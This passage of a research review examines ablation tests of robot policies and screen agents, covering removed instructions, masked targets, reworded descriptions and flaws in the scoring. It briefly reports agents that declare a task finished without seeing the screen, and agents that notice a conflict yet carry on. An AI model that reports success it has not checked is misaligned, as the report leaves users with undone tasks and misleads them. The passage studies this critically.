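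With b losses, c gains and n items, the standard error of the drop is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 − 0.5) / 200 ≈ 0.025.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0 to 10 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 200 items would have widened it to about −1.5 to 11.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval because differences in item difficulty no longer add to the uncertainty.

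The exact McNemar test uses only the 26 items that changed. If removing the instruction made losses and gains equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, would be about 0.08. This is weak evidence of a drop, but it is not evidence that the drop is zero, since a loss of nearly 10 points would also fit the data. To claim that the instruction makes no practical difference, the researcher would have to decide beforehand how small a drop counts as negligible and show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold.

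If the agent had lost 10 items and gained none, the drop would again be 5 points, with an interval of about 2 to 8 points and a p-value of 0.002. Two experiments with the same ΔP can therefore provide very different evidence, and readers can't tell them apart if a paper reports only the two averages.

Some of the 26 changes may have nothing to do with the instruction. Many agents sample their output, and π0.5 starts every movement from random noise. If an agent with a 90% chance of success on every item ran twice on the same 200 items with the same input, its outcome would differ on 36 of them on average. The researcher therefore needs a second run with the original input to measure how often the agent's outcomes change by chance.

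The calculation also assumes independent items. Steps from the same phone task share a goal and often an app, so 200 steps from 40 tasks contain less information than 200 unrelated steps. To account for this, one can resample whole tasks when computing the interval. Results also vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 three times, changing only the random seed. With swapped objects in LIBERO-Long, the three versions succeeded in 40.4%, 32.2% and 31.6% of episodes. An interval computed from one trained model therefore gives little information about what another training run would produce.

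### Removing a cue at test time and training without it

All the comparisons so far test what an agent trained on complete inputs relies on, by altering its input after training. A researcher can instead train a new model that never receives the cue, which tests what a model can learn from the rest of the data.

The second method, training a model on only part of its input, comes from research on language. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models on the hypothesis alone. On six of ten data sets, these models beat a program that always gave the most common answer. On SNLI, the largest, the hypothesis-only model scored 69.0% and the program 34.3%. Thomason,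 Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, applied the method to agents that follow written routes through houses, replacing the missing input with zeros. In unfamiliar houses, a model without images reached the destination in 22.1% of cases and the full model in 19.6%, but the full model was ahead, by 21.8% to 13.9%, when both learned from their own mistakes along the way. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warned that a data set can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input model fails. They hid one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the answer. A model that sees one sentence can't exploit this, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either. They found a milder case in SNLI, where adding only the last noun of the premise raised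 a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%.

The success of a partial-input model also does not prove that a full model takes the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a replacement test on examples that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly. They rewrote the rest of the input so that a different answer became right. Their full model answered 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples correctly for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the other. It had learned to use the context, but not reliably, from data that could largely be solved without it. Elazar and colleagues obtained mixed results over ten data sets. When they gave the language model GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it became less sensitive to a replaced sentence.

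In each of three pilot experiments, Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy without instructions. The first used 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. On average, a policy could do nearly as well on these tasks from the image alone.

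The results for individual tasks are less uniform. The policy without instructions did better than the one with them on 10 tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on one. It moved an object from a plate to a bowl in 26% of trials, compared with 60% for the policy with instructions, and from a cutting board to a tiered basket in 20%, compared with 56%. It was better at putting a bottle in a cabinet, succeeding in 70% of trials compared with 46%. With 50 trials per task, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 8 points. Among 24 tasks, even the 24-point gain could be luck, but the two large losses are unlikely to be. The instructions, or something the model learned with their help, probably mattered on a few tasks and very little on most.

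In the second experiment, on LIBERO, the image-only policy failed only on LIBERO-Goal. That failure doesn't make LIBERO-Goal a test of grounding, because a policy with an instruction shortcut could solve it by learning one movement for each of the ten sentences, as Feng and colleagues' warning suggests. An image-only policy can't reveal this shortcut. Detecting it would require training a policy on the words alone or rearranging the objects.

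In the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained policies on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images. The image-only policy, which received no instructions, had a success rate near 0%. Lian and colleagues consider this the key evidence for the scene shortcut, because the policy had fitted its training data reasonably well but failed in SimplerEnv. The result shows that what a policy learns from images alone can fail to transfer. However, their ordinary model, trained on the same data with instructions, succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv trials. It must have learned something that the image-only policy had not, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary training reduces a policy to its image-only counterpart.

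Fang and colleagues made the missing comparison for LIBERO by taking three ordinary policies, trained with instructions, and removing the instructions only at test time.

| Policy, tested without instructions | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained with instructions | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
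| π0.5, trained with instructions | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0, trained with instructions | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

With their instructions, the three ordinary policies succeeded in 85% to 99% of episodes on every suite. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT performed almost exactly like the image-only policy, which never had any, as expected if it relies on the scene shortcut. But on LIBERO-Object, π0 without instructions fell far below the image-only policy, so it hadn't learned to do the tasks from images alone, even though the data allowed it.

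It is unclear what π0 needed from the instruction, and the empty input may simply have disrupted its behaviour. Fang and colleagues also found that in 50 trials without an instruction, π0.5's grasps still centred on the object from the training task. In some of the episodes it failed, π0.5 may therefore have attempted the right task without completing it.

Developers can blank some instructions during training so that the agent gets used to blanks, but this can also teach it to act without language. Fang and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 this way. When they gave it a new instruction in a familiar scene, it touched the named object in only 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary version. Testing the retrained version with blank instructions would therefore not measure how much the ordinary version relies on language.

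## Removing instruction words and action words from screen agents

Cheng and colleagues released Agent-ScanKit in October 2025 to test whether screen agents reason about their tasks or recall patterns from training. They first ran 18 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five collections of recorded tasks: AndroidControl, AITZ and GUI-Odyssey for phones, GUI-Act for phones and websites, and OmniAct for websites and Windows desktops. Ordinary scores varied widely. With atomic instructions, UI-TARS-7B-SFT got 89.6% of AndroidControl steps right, but it finished at most 1% of the whole tasks in GUI-Odyssey.

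For their language tests, Cheng and colleagues chose nine agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used steps that need text, such as typing a search term or opening an app by name. For each agent, they kept only the steps it had got right with its full input. The original accuracy is therefore 100%, and the score drop is the share of steps that become wrong.

This restriction removes steps that were already too hard, but it also gives each agent a different set of steps. With atomic instructions, OS-Genesis-7B got only 55.4% of all AndroidControl steps right, so it was probably tested on easier steps than UI-TARS-7B-SFT. And because every step starts out right, chance variation can only lower the score. An agent that samples its answers and has a 90% chance of success on every step would appear to lose 10 points if it were rerun on the same input.

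### A missing verb and a false step

In the word-level test, Cheng and colleagues replaced the first word of the atomic instruction, usually the verb, with "[]", so "Type lord of the rings" would become "[] lord of the rings". In the sentence-level test, they replaced the whole atomic instruction with "Click the Amazon APP", whatever the task was. The table gives the resulting losses in percentage points. "Type" is the loss in action-type accuracy, and "step" is the loss in step success, which also requires the right text.

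| Agent | Verb missing: type | Verb missing: step | False instruction: type | False instruction: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 5.3 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 4.7 | 18.8 | 50.5 | 63.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.4 | 34.4 | 19.7 | 41.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 3.4 | 34.8 | 70.4 | 76.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 1.9 | 40.8 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
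| OS-Genesis-7B | 30.5 | 57.1 | 67.7 | 85.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.0 | 57.7 | 70.1 | 97.7 |

A missing verb doesn't change the right action. The agent still has to type the same words or open the same app, so its score shouldn't fall if it can work out the verb, and a large drop is a failure. The instruction "Click the Amazon APP" asks for a different action, but Cheng and colleagues still score the answer against the original step. An agent that obeys the instruction gets the step wrong, so they treat a large drop in this test as a sign that the agent follows instructions. By these standards, Aguvis-7B is the best of the nine agents at coping without the verb and the worst at following instructions, while GUI-Owl-7B is the reverse.

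The table ranks the agents by how much step success they lose without the verb, and ranking them by their loss under the false instruction gives almost the same order. Only UI-TARS-7B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.98. Both tests probably mainly measure how much an agent's answer depends on the atomic instruction, since an agent that relies entirely on that sentence will do worse whether the verb is missing or the instruction is false. If the tests instead measured skill at inferring a verb and willingness to follow instructions, those two traits would have to be almost perfect opposites, which seems unlikely.

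Cheng and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that low values in the two tests together reflect dependence on visual memory. But they had introduced the word-level test by saying that the drop should stay small if the agent correctly infers the missing word. Without further evidence, a small drop can't show whether the agent inferred the word or relied on visual memory.

Eight of the nine agents lost at most 5.4 points of action-type accuracy when the verb was removed. This is unsurprising, because the rest of the sentence often implies the verb. For example, "[] lord of the rings in the search bar" almost certainly refers to typing, and an open keyboard would confirm it. An agent can recover the verb in such a case without visual memory or much reasoning.

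The losses in step success are harder to explain, since the text to be typed is still in the instruction. GUI-Owl-7B chose the right type of action but entered the wrong text on 52.7% of its steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no agent can reliably infer what to enter from an instruction without its first word, but Aguvis-7B did so on 94.8% of its steps. The other agents' losses could come partly from the scoring, which requires an exact match. An agent that typed "lord of the rings in the search bar", or copied the brackets into the search field, would fail. Agents may also treat the brackets as an unfilled blank. To separate these effects from the effect of removing the verb, a researcher could delete the verb without leaving brackets, replace a less important word with brackets, or swap "Type" for "Enter".

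A large drop under the false instruction shows that the agent's answer changed, but the agent may have been confused rather than obedient, especially as a screen with a half-filled search field seldom shows an Amazon icon to click. GUI-Owl-7B lost 97.7 points of step success but only 70.1 of action-type accuracy. On the remaining 27.6% of steps, it still typed something or opened an app, but with the wrong text. It may have opened Amazon instead of the app the user wanted, which would also count as following the false instruction. Such cases could be common, because 608 of the 1,240 AndroidControl steps that involve typing or opening an app are app-opening steps. Counting how many answers chose Amazon would settle the matter, just as Fang and colleagues counted "faithful" outcomes for robots.

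### Where the right text came from

Cheng and colleagues attribute the low losses of Aguvis-7B, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-R1-7B to visual memory. This is very hard to believe for Aguvis-7B, which still produced exactly the right text on 93.4% of its steps under the false instruction. A model can't tell what the user is looking for from an empty search field, even if it has seen many similar ones. Unless Aguvis-7B had memorised the test tasks themselves, the words must have come from some other text in the prompt, most likely the user's goal.

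Cheng and colleagues don't say explicitly whether the goal stayed in the prompt. They describe the low-level setting as one with "atomic instructions based on queries", and their formulas use the letter g for the goal in some places and for the atomic instruction in others. But one of their additional experiments suggests that the agents had other text. On steps that require a click, they gave UI-TARS-7B-SFT neither the image nor the atomic instruction, and it still chose the right type of action 39.7% of the time. They attribute this to "absolute memory". But if only a fixed prompt had remained, the input would have been identical at every step, and an agent that doesn't sample its answers would have scored either 0% or 100%. Something in the input must have varied, and the goal and the action history are the obvious candidates.

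If the prompt included the goal, ignoring the false step can be sensible. Suppose the goal is to search for "lord of the rings", the search field is active, and the false step is to click the Amazon app. A person might well conclude that the step was a mistake and type the title. Aguvis-7B would then have been using the language of the goal instead of the step.

The agents may also have had different amounts of text left to use after the words were removed, because Cheng and colleagues used each developer's official prompt, and these prompts differ. If GUI-Owl-7B's prompt presented the goal less prominently, or left it out when an atomic instruction was available, the prompt would partly explain the agent's loss of 97.7 points.

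The same study also provides a simpler removal test, because it reports each agent's ordinary benchmark scores with and without atomic instructions. Without them, Aguvis-7B's step success on AndroidControl fell from 78.0% to 58.8%, and GUI-Owl-7B's fell from 69.0% to 56.9%. On AITZ, Aguvis-7B lost 31.3 points and GUI-Owl-7B lost 13.3. By this measure, Aguvis-7B depends more on atomic instructions than GUI-Owl-7B does, the opposite of what the false instruction suggested. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since the benchmark scores cover every kind of action and include steps that the agent got wrong. But the scores make it hard to argue that Aguvis-7B ignores atomic instructions altogether, and it seems to benefit from useful ones while disregarding an absurd one.

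A false step that is possible on the current screen would be more informative. If the goal is "search for lord of the rings" and the atomic instruction is "Type harry potter", the text the agent types shows which one it used. Running the same steps without the goal would then show whether the agent can follow the atomic instruction alone.

### Screen only and instruction only

Some actions need no text or position, such as waiting, pressing the back or home button (PRESS in the study), or declaring the task finished (COMPLETE). For these, Cheng and colleagues tested whether either the current screen or the atomic instruction was sufficient alone, again using steps the agent had got right with all its inputs. They call success with the screen alone a visual shortcut and success with the instruction alone an action shortcut. The table gives the percentage of steps that two of the agents still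 got right.

| Action | UI-TARS-7B-SFT, screen only | UI-TARS-7B-SFT, instruction only | Aguvis-7B, screen only | Aguvis-7B, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 68.1 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 96.8 |
| PRESS | 11.9 | 85.2 | 99.6 | 94.8 |
| COMPLETE | 49.7 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 0.1 |

Aguvis-7B pressed the right button on 99.6% of the PRESS steps with only the screen and on 94.8% with only the instruction. If both tests used the same steps, it was right in both on at least 94.4% of them, because it failed one or the other on at most 5.6%. For UI-TARS-7B-SFT, the same calculation gives at least 67.3% of WAIT steps. All these steps would count as both a visual shortcut and an action shortcut in the study, although the agent may just have had two cues that were each sufficient. The percentages therefore don't show which cue the agent used when it had both.

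These results do rule out the possibility that both agents were simply giving a default response to missing input. An agent that always waits when there is no image, for example, would get a perfect score on WAIT steps, but a fixed response could be right for only one of the three actions. With the instruction alone, UI-TARS-7B-SFT did well on all three, so it must have read the instruction. Aguvis-7B did well on all three with the screen alone, so something in the remaining input indicated which action was due.

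A loading symbol on the screen could prompt an agent to wait, and a confirmation message could suggest that the task is done. It is less clear how a screen could reveal that the user wants to go back, since going back is possible almost everywhere. Cheng and colleagues report that agents generally do poorly on these actions, so the steps that Aguvis-7B originally got right may be mostly the few where the screen makes the answer obvious. It would help to know how often Aguvis-7B, given only the screen, presses back on steps where another action is correct.

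An agent can press back on request without looking at the screen, so a high PRESS score with the instruction alone is not a defect. GUI-Owl-7B was right on only 1.8% of its PRESS steps with the screen alone and 2.2% with the instruction alone. Cheng and colleagues welcome this agent's results as a shift towards decisions that combine both inputs, but needing both is no obvious advantage for pressing a button on request. GUI-Owl-7B also never waited when given only the instruction to wait, so the missing image may have disrupted it.

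COMPLETE is a more worrying case because the instruction can be wrong about the state of the screen. UI-TARS-7B-SFT declared the task finished on 98.5% of these steps without seeing the screen. Aguvis-7B almost never did so, even though it would wait or press a button based on the instruction alone. An agent that reports success based only on an instruction could leave an order unsent. However, this test doesn't show whether UI-TARS-7B-SFT would overlook contrary evidence, because it had no screen to check. Testing that would require showing it an unsent order form together with the instruction to finish.

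### The same button in different words

An agent could read its instructions in all these tests and still do little more than match words. If told to click "Pictures", it could look for that word on the screen and click there. More recent tests check for this by changing how the instruction describes the target without changing the target.

*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark, which has 1,712 instructions for 100 Windows screenshots, about 17 for each target element. One instruction might ask for the Pictures icon in the Illustrations section, another for the icon between "Table" and "Online Pictures". GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions and checked whether each was accurate and fitted only one element, and people then reviewed them. The models only have to find the element, not choose an action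 type. A click counts as a miss if it falls outside the element's borders.

For comparison, Jandial and colleagues took the clearest descriptions and changed only their language, with spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases. The table gives miss rates for five of their twelve models.

| Model | Different descriptions | Changed language only |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 13.5% | 3.0% |
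| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% |

The models handle misspelt or reworded instructions well, but do much worse when the instruction identifies the element in a different way. The difference between the columns overstates the effect of switching descriptions, because the misspelt and reworded instructions were based on the easiest descriptions. Jandial and colleagues also found that misses become more frequent as descriptions get less specific. They deliberately chose elements that are easy to confuse with their neighbours, so the miss rates for ordinary buttons should be lower.

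Switching descriptions is a nuisance change because the correct click stays the same. An agent that ignored the words and always clicked the same spot would get the best possible score on one of the benchmark's measures, the average distance of a model's clicks from their centre. Misses are more revealing, because when a model finds an element under one description but not another, the words have affected its click in a way that their shared meaning doesn't explain.

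To study difficult wordings, Jandial and colleagues built a program that uses the descriptions a model handles well to generate harder ones until the model fails. They ran it on 50 screenshots with two models, checked the failures by hand, and found that up to 84% of the descriptions that caused a failure were accurate. Of the descriptions that UGround-V1-7B failed on, its smaller version also failed on 62.5%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 34.4% and Operator on only 12.5%, so most were evidently clear enough for a better model to follow.

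Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) removed the target's name altogether in *GUI-Perturbed*. They wrote two instructions for each of 390 steps from recorded web tasks. The direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), while the relational one gives only its position relative to a neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Given the relational instruction, an agent that matches words would tend to click the neighbour, because it is the only element named.

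| Model | Direct | Relational | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 |

In a qualitative review of the failures, Wang and colleagues found clicks on matching text, for instance on the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it. Some models also confused directions, or named the right element in their written reasoning but clicked elsewhere. Wang and colleagues don't report how common each error was, so word matching explains an unknown part of the drop. Some of the relational instructions may also have been ambiguous, because a page can have several buttons above "Email". They rejected ambiguous instructions by hand but don't report a human score for comparison.

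The three models share the same base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and differ only in later training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had extensive additional training on screens, was better than the base model with direct instructions but 10 points worse with relational ones. This is consistent with that training having mainly taught it to find elements by name. But GTA1-7B, a version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks, did best on both kinds of instruction. Letting UI-TARS-1.5-7B reason in writing before it clicked also reduced its drop from direct to relational instructions, from 63.3 to 48.7 points. It could evidently use spatial descriptions to some extent, but often failed to without the extra step.

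Milder changes in wording still matter for some elements. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) took the existing instructions for 564 screen elements and added three equivalent versions of each, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. Qwen3-VL-4B found 73.4% of the elements with at least one of the four wordings but only 56.0% with all four, so its success varied between wordings for 17.4% of the elements. Shi and colleagues then trained the model to describe an element in its own words and find it again from each description, which raised the share found with all four wordings to 60.5% and reduced the share with mixed results to 14.8%. Some of the remaining variation may be chance, which four runs with identical wording would measure.

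## Hiding, erasing and cropping what is on the screen

Cheng and colleagues also altered the screenshots while leaving the instructions unchanged. An agent that relies on a button's usual position may click there even when the button is gone, while one that relies on seeing the button should do something else. They tested eleven agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters on steps that require a click, and again kept only the steps that each agent had got right with its full input.

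### Three alterations and two extra measures

Masking covers the target with a 50-pixel black block. Erasing replaces a 50-pixel area at the target with colours calculated from the surrounding pixels. For cropping, Cheng and colleagues divide the screen into quarters, keep the quarter that contains the target, and enlarge it to the size of the full screen. The target is still visible, but it is larger and usually in a different place.

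As mentioned earlier, a small loss of step success counts as a sign of memory after masking or erasing, but of reasoning after cropping. Two extra measures describe what the agent did instead of whether it was right. Visual memory consistency (VMC) is the share of steps at which the agent clicked close to its own original click:

VMC = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[‖pᵢ′ − pᵢ‖ ≤ γ].

Here N is the number of steps, pᵢ is the agent's click on the original screen at step i, pᵢ′ is its click on the altered screen, and γ is 50 pixels. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. The reflection score (RS) is the share of steps at which the agent goes back, goes to the home screen, waits or declares the task finished. If aᵢ′ is its action on the altered screen, then

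RS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ′ ∈ {back, home, wait, complete}].

The table gives results for seven of the eleven agents. "Loss" is the drop in step success in percentage points, and "same click" is VMC in percent.

| Agent | Masked: loss | Masked: same click | Masked: reflection | Erased: loss | Erased: same click | Cropped: loss | Cropped: same click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 97.2 | 47.0 | 0.7 |
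| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.3 | 94.4 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 83.5 | 98.8 | 86.0 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 | 79.5 | 3.7 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 44.6 | 0.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 34.0 | 69.7 | 5.5 | 33.8 | 60.9 | 36.5 | 1.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 | 60.6 | 4.0 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.6 | 0.8 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 56.0 | 42.9 | 1.3 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 44.8 | 45.3 | 8.6 | 42.6 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 0.7 |

When the target was masked, Aguvis-7B repeated its click in 99.5% of cases and almost never went back, waited or stopped. AgentCPM-GUI-8B repeated its click in 46.0% of cases and had a reflection score of 18.2%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most agents depend heavily on remembered positions, and that reinforcement learning combined with written reasoning reduces this. The second conclusion is doubtful, because OS-Atlas-Pro-7B had neither and repeated its click least often, in 45.3% of cases.

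Two of the values for Aguvis-7B are hard to reconcile. It clicked within 50 pixels of its original position on 99.5% of the masked steps, yet it failed 13.3% of them. All the original clicks were correct, so about one in eight would have to be close enough to the edge of the accepted area for a shift of 50 pixels or less to make it wrong. The values after erasing, a loss of 1.8 points and 97.2% repeated clicks, are consistent with each other, so there is little doubt that Aguvis-7B usually repeats its click when the target is missing.

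### Why cropping is better evidence of replayed coordinates

When the target is masked, an agent may still click its location because it remembers the position, infers it from the rest of the screen, or can still see part of the button. Cropping distinguishes these causes because it changes the target's position in the image.

Suppose positions run from 0 to 1000 in each direction and a button in the top left quarter is at (300, 200). Enlarging that quarter to fill the screen doubles both coordinates, moving the button to (600, 400), about 361 units away. An agent that finds the button clicks there, so it succeeds and its VMC is near zero. An agent that replays the old coordinates clicks at (300, 200) and fails. An agent that clicks at random also fails, but it rarely hits the old position, since a circle of radius 50 around that point covers only 0.8% of the screen.

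OS-Genesis-7B lost 98.8 points of step success after cropping and still clicked near the old coordinates in 86.0% of cases. A model that located the enlarged button or clicked at random would not produce this combination. OS-Genesis-8B, which builds on a different base model, lost 96.2 points and clicked near the old coordinates in 95.6% of cases. Evidently, neither model based its clicks on the target's visible position.

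The clicks may not have come from the model's weights either. Cheng and colleagues' definition of the input allows for data besides the screenshot. If a developer's prompt also listed each element's original position, an agent could copy the old coordinates from there. Only the two OS-Genesis agents behaved this way, which a shared prompt format could explain. A researcher would therefore have to check the prompt before attributing the clicks to memory.

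Aguvis-7B's results suggest that a repeated click on a masked screen reveals little about how the model chose where to click. After cropping, the model repeated its click in only 0.7% of cases and still found the target in 53%, so it can't have been replaying fixed coordinates regardless of the image. When the layout was intact, it probably used it to locate the missing target, perhaps helped by expectations about where such buttons sit.

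Most of the other agents also abandoned their old coordinates after cropping, but lost between 36.5 and 62.0 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this loss to a failure of reasoning once spatial memory no longer helps. Some of it may come from the crop itself. Many phone controls extend across the middle of the screen, such as the search bar centred at x = 539 in the earlier AndroidControl example. Cropping cuts such a bar in half and moves its original centre to the edge of the new image. An agent that clicks the middle of the visible half would activate the bar on a real phone, but would fail the test if the scoring program still required a click at the original centre.

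Enlarging the picture need not be harmful in itself. In *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding*, Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) let agents zoom in on relevant regions, which improved results by more than 28% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements on desktop screens. The comparison is loose, because those agents had 72 billion parameters and the method was designed to help them, but it suggests that the missing context, the halved controls and the moved target matter more than the enlargement.

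A milder change in scale also had a much smaller effect. Wang and colleagues displayed their web pages at 70% zoom, which moves the elements but keeps the page coherent, and counted a click as correct only if it fell inside the target. With direct instructions, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 3.6 for GTA1-7B and 3.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across all instructions and settings, 485 of 4,680 pairs went from right to wrong and 241 went from wrong to right. Some clicks landed where the target had been at the original scale, and Wang and colleagues infer that the models memorise positions. However, a model that generally replayed positions would have lost far more than 3 to 8 points.

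In live tests for *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) changed display settings such as font size, screen orientation and pixel density while agents worked on AndroidWorld tasks. Agents often clicked where the target would have been in the usual layout, saw no change, and clicked the same spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times. The repetition alone is weak evidence of memory, since a program that receives nearly the same screen twice will tend to give the same answer. The match with the old layout is stronger evidence, but the study's description of this error is based on a manual review that didn't count how often it occurred.

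### What an agent can still see or infer

Cheng and colleagues define masking as blackening the target's whole area, but they used a fixed 50-pixel block. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, that block would hide less than 5% of a full-width button's length, and much of the label could remain readable. Clicking the button would then be ordinary grounded use. The block does cover a small icon, so results for icons and wide buttons should be reported separately.

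Even when the target is fully hidden, its neighbours can reveal its place, as on the number pad with an unreadable 5. The block covering the target can also reveal it. If the instruction is to press the third icon in a toolbar and a black square sits between the second and fourth icons, the square is the obvious place to click. Erasing the target partly avoids this. GUI-R1-7B repeated 79.5% of its clicks on masked screens but only 54.2% on erased ones, as we would expect if the block had been guiding it. AgentCPM-GUI-8B did the opposite, repeating 46.0% on masked screens and 56.0% on erased ones, perhaps because a black block is a clearer sign that something is wrong than a smooth patch of background.

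Cheng and colleagues tried to separate these sources by removing more of the input. Without the screen or the atomic instruction, UI-TARS-7B-SFT still chose the right type of action on 39.7% of steps and got the whole step right on 15.1%. When they restored the masked screen but not the atomic instruction, these figures rose to 81.3% and 53.8%.

The correct action was always a click. Without a screen, UI-TARS-7B-SFT clicked on 39.7% of the steps, and about 38% of those clicks counted as correct. Random clicks would have been correct at most about 6% of the time, so the agent must have had some idea where to click. It could have got this from the goal and the previous actions, which were probably still in the prompt. An agent that knows it has to search for something can guess that the search bar is near the top, because search bars usually are, without remembering a particular screen.

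Restoring the masked screen raised step success by 38.7 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to global visual memory, meaning that the overall look of the screen triggers a learned click. But seeing the neighbouring buttons, or the uncovered part of the target, would also produce this gain. Moving the surrounding elements together, as in the number pad example, would distinguish these explanations.

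### How a wrong click can count as right

The masking results also depend on the generous 14% rule for clicks, which Cheng and colleagues use for all their data sets. The rule comes from *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of recorded phone use. A tap counts as correct if it is within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, or within the same detected element after its borders are enlarged to 240% of their size. Rawles, Li and colleagues had to detect the elements from screenshots, which was unreliable. Li and colleagues had better information about the elements in AndroidControl, so they could use the stricter rule described earlier.

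On a phone screen 2,400 pixels high that lists contacts in rows of 160 pixels, neighbouring rows are 160/2,400 × 1000 ≈ 67 units apart on a scale from 0 to 1000. If the centre of the correct row is at (500, 500), a click two rows below it lands at about (500, 633). The distance is 133 units, or 13.3%, so the click counts as correct even though it opens the wrong contact. The same is true two rows above, so clicks on any of five rows count as correct.

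If a black block covers the correct row and the agent clicks the next one instead, the block has changed the agent's behaviour. But step success stays the same, and the small loss is then counted as a sign of memory. In practice, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B repeated its click on 39.1% of steps after erasing but was scored correct on 57.4%. If both figures refer to the same steps, then on at least 18.3% of them it clicked more than 50 pixels from its original position and was still scored correct.

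VMC is stricter about small shifts, but it has the opposite weakness. A 50-pixel shift may be enough to reach another button on a crowded screen, while an agent could move its click several hundred pixels along a full-width button and still press the same control. Recording which element each click activates would be more informative.

The tolerance also makes cropping a harder test than masking. Enlarging the screen doubles the distance between the contacts, so the row that was 133 units away is now 267. An agent that makes the same wrong click on both screens gets credit for it on the original but not on the crop. Some of the loss after cropping may therefore come from clicks that were already wrong on the original screen.

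### What should an agent do when the button is missing?

If a black block is a display fault, clicking the hidden button is sensible, because the button would still work. If the button is gone, the agent might scroll, look for another route or tell the user. Cheng and colleagues don't define the correct response, so neither a repeated click nor a different action is clearly a success or a failure.

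The reflection score covers only some of the reasonable responses. On 25.6% of the masked steps, UI-TARS-1.5-7B no longer clicked, but its reflection score was only 4.0%. On the other 21.6%, it may have scrolled to find the target or typed something. The score also excludes clicks that explore another route. In examples from the study, GUI-R1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B responded to a masked target by turning to a search box and a page of app details. Declaring the task finished does count as reflection, although it would mislead the user if the task isn't done.

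Other tests define what the agent should do. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) kept the screenshot but changed the instruction to one that could not be carried out on that screen, such as asking for a red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent should then terminate the task. On 874 such cases, each checked by two people, UI-TARS-1.5-7B terminated 5.0% of the time and GPT-5 1.1%. When prompted to check first whether the request was possible, they terminated 23.6% and 48.4% of the time, and their success on feasible tasks hardly changed.

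So an agent may be able to recognise a problem and still click because it expects to have to act. Huang and colleagues also found agents that mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then carried on. A low reflection score therefore doesn't show that an agent relies on memory. A higher score doesn't mean that an agent recognises impossible requests either, since AgentCPM-GUI-8B had the highest reflection score after masking but terminated in only 0.2% of cases in this test, and in 0.8% with the additional prompt.

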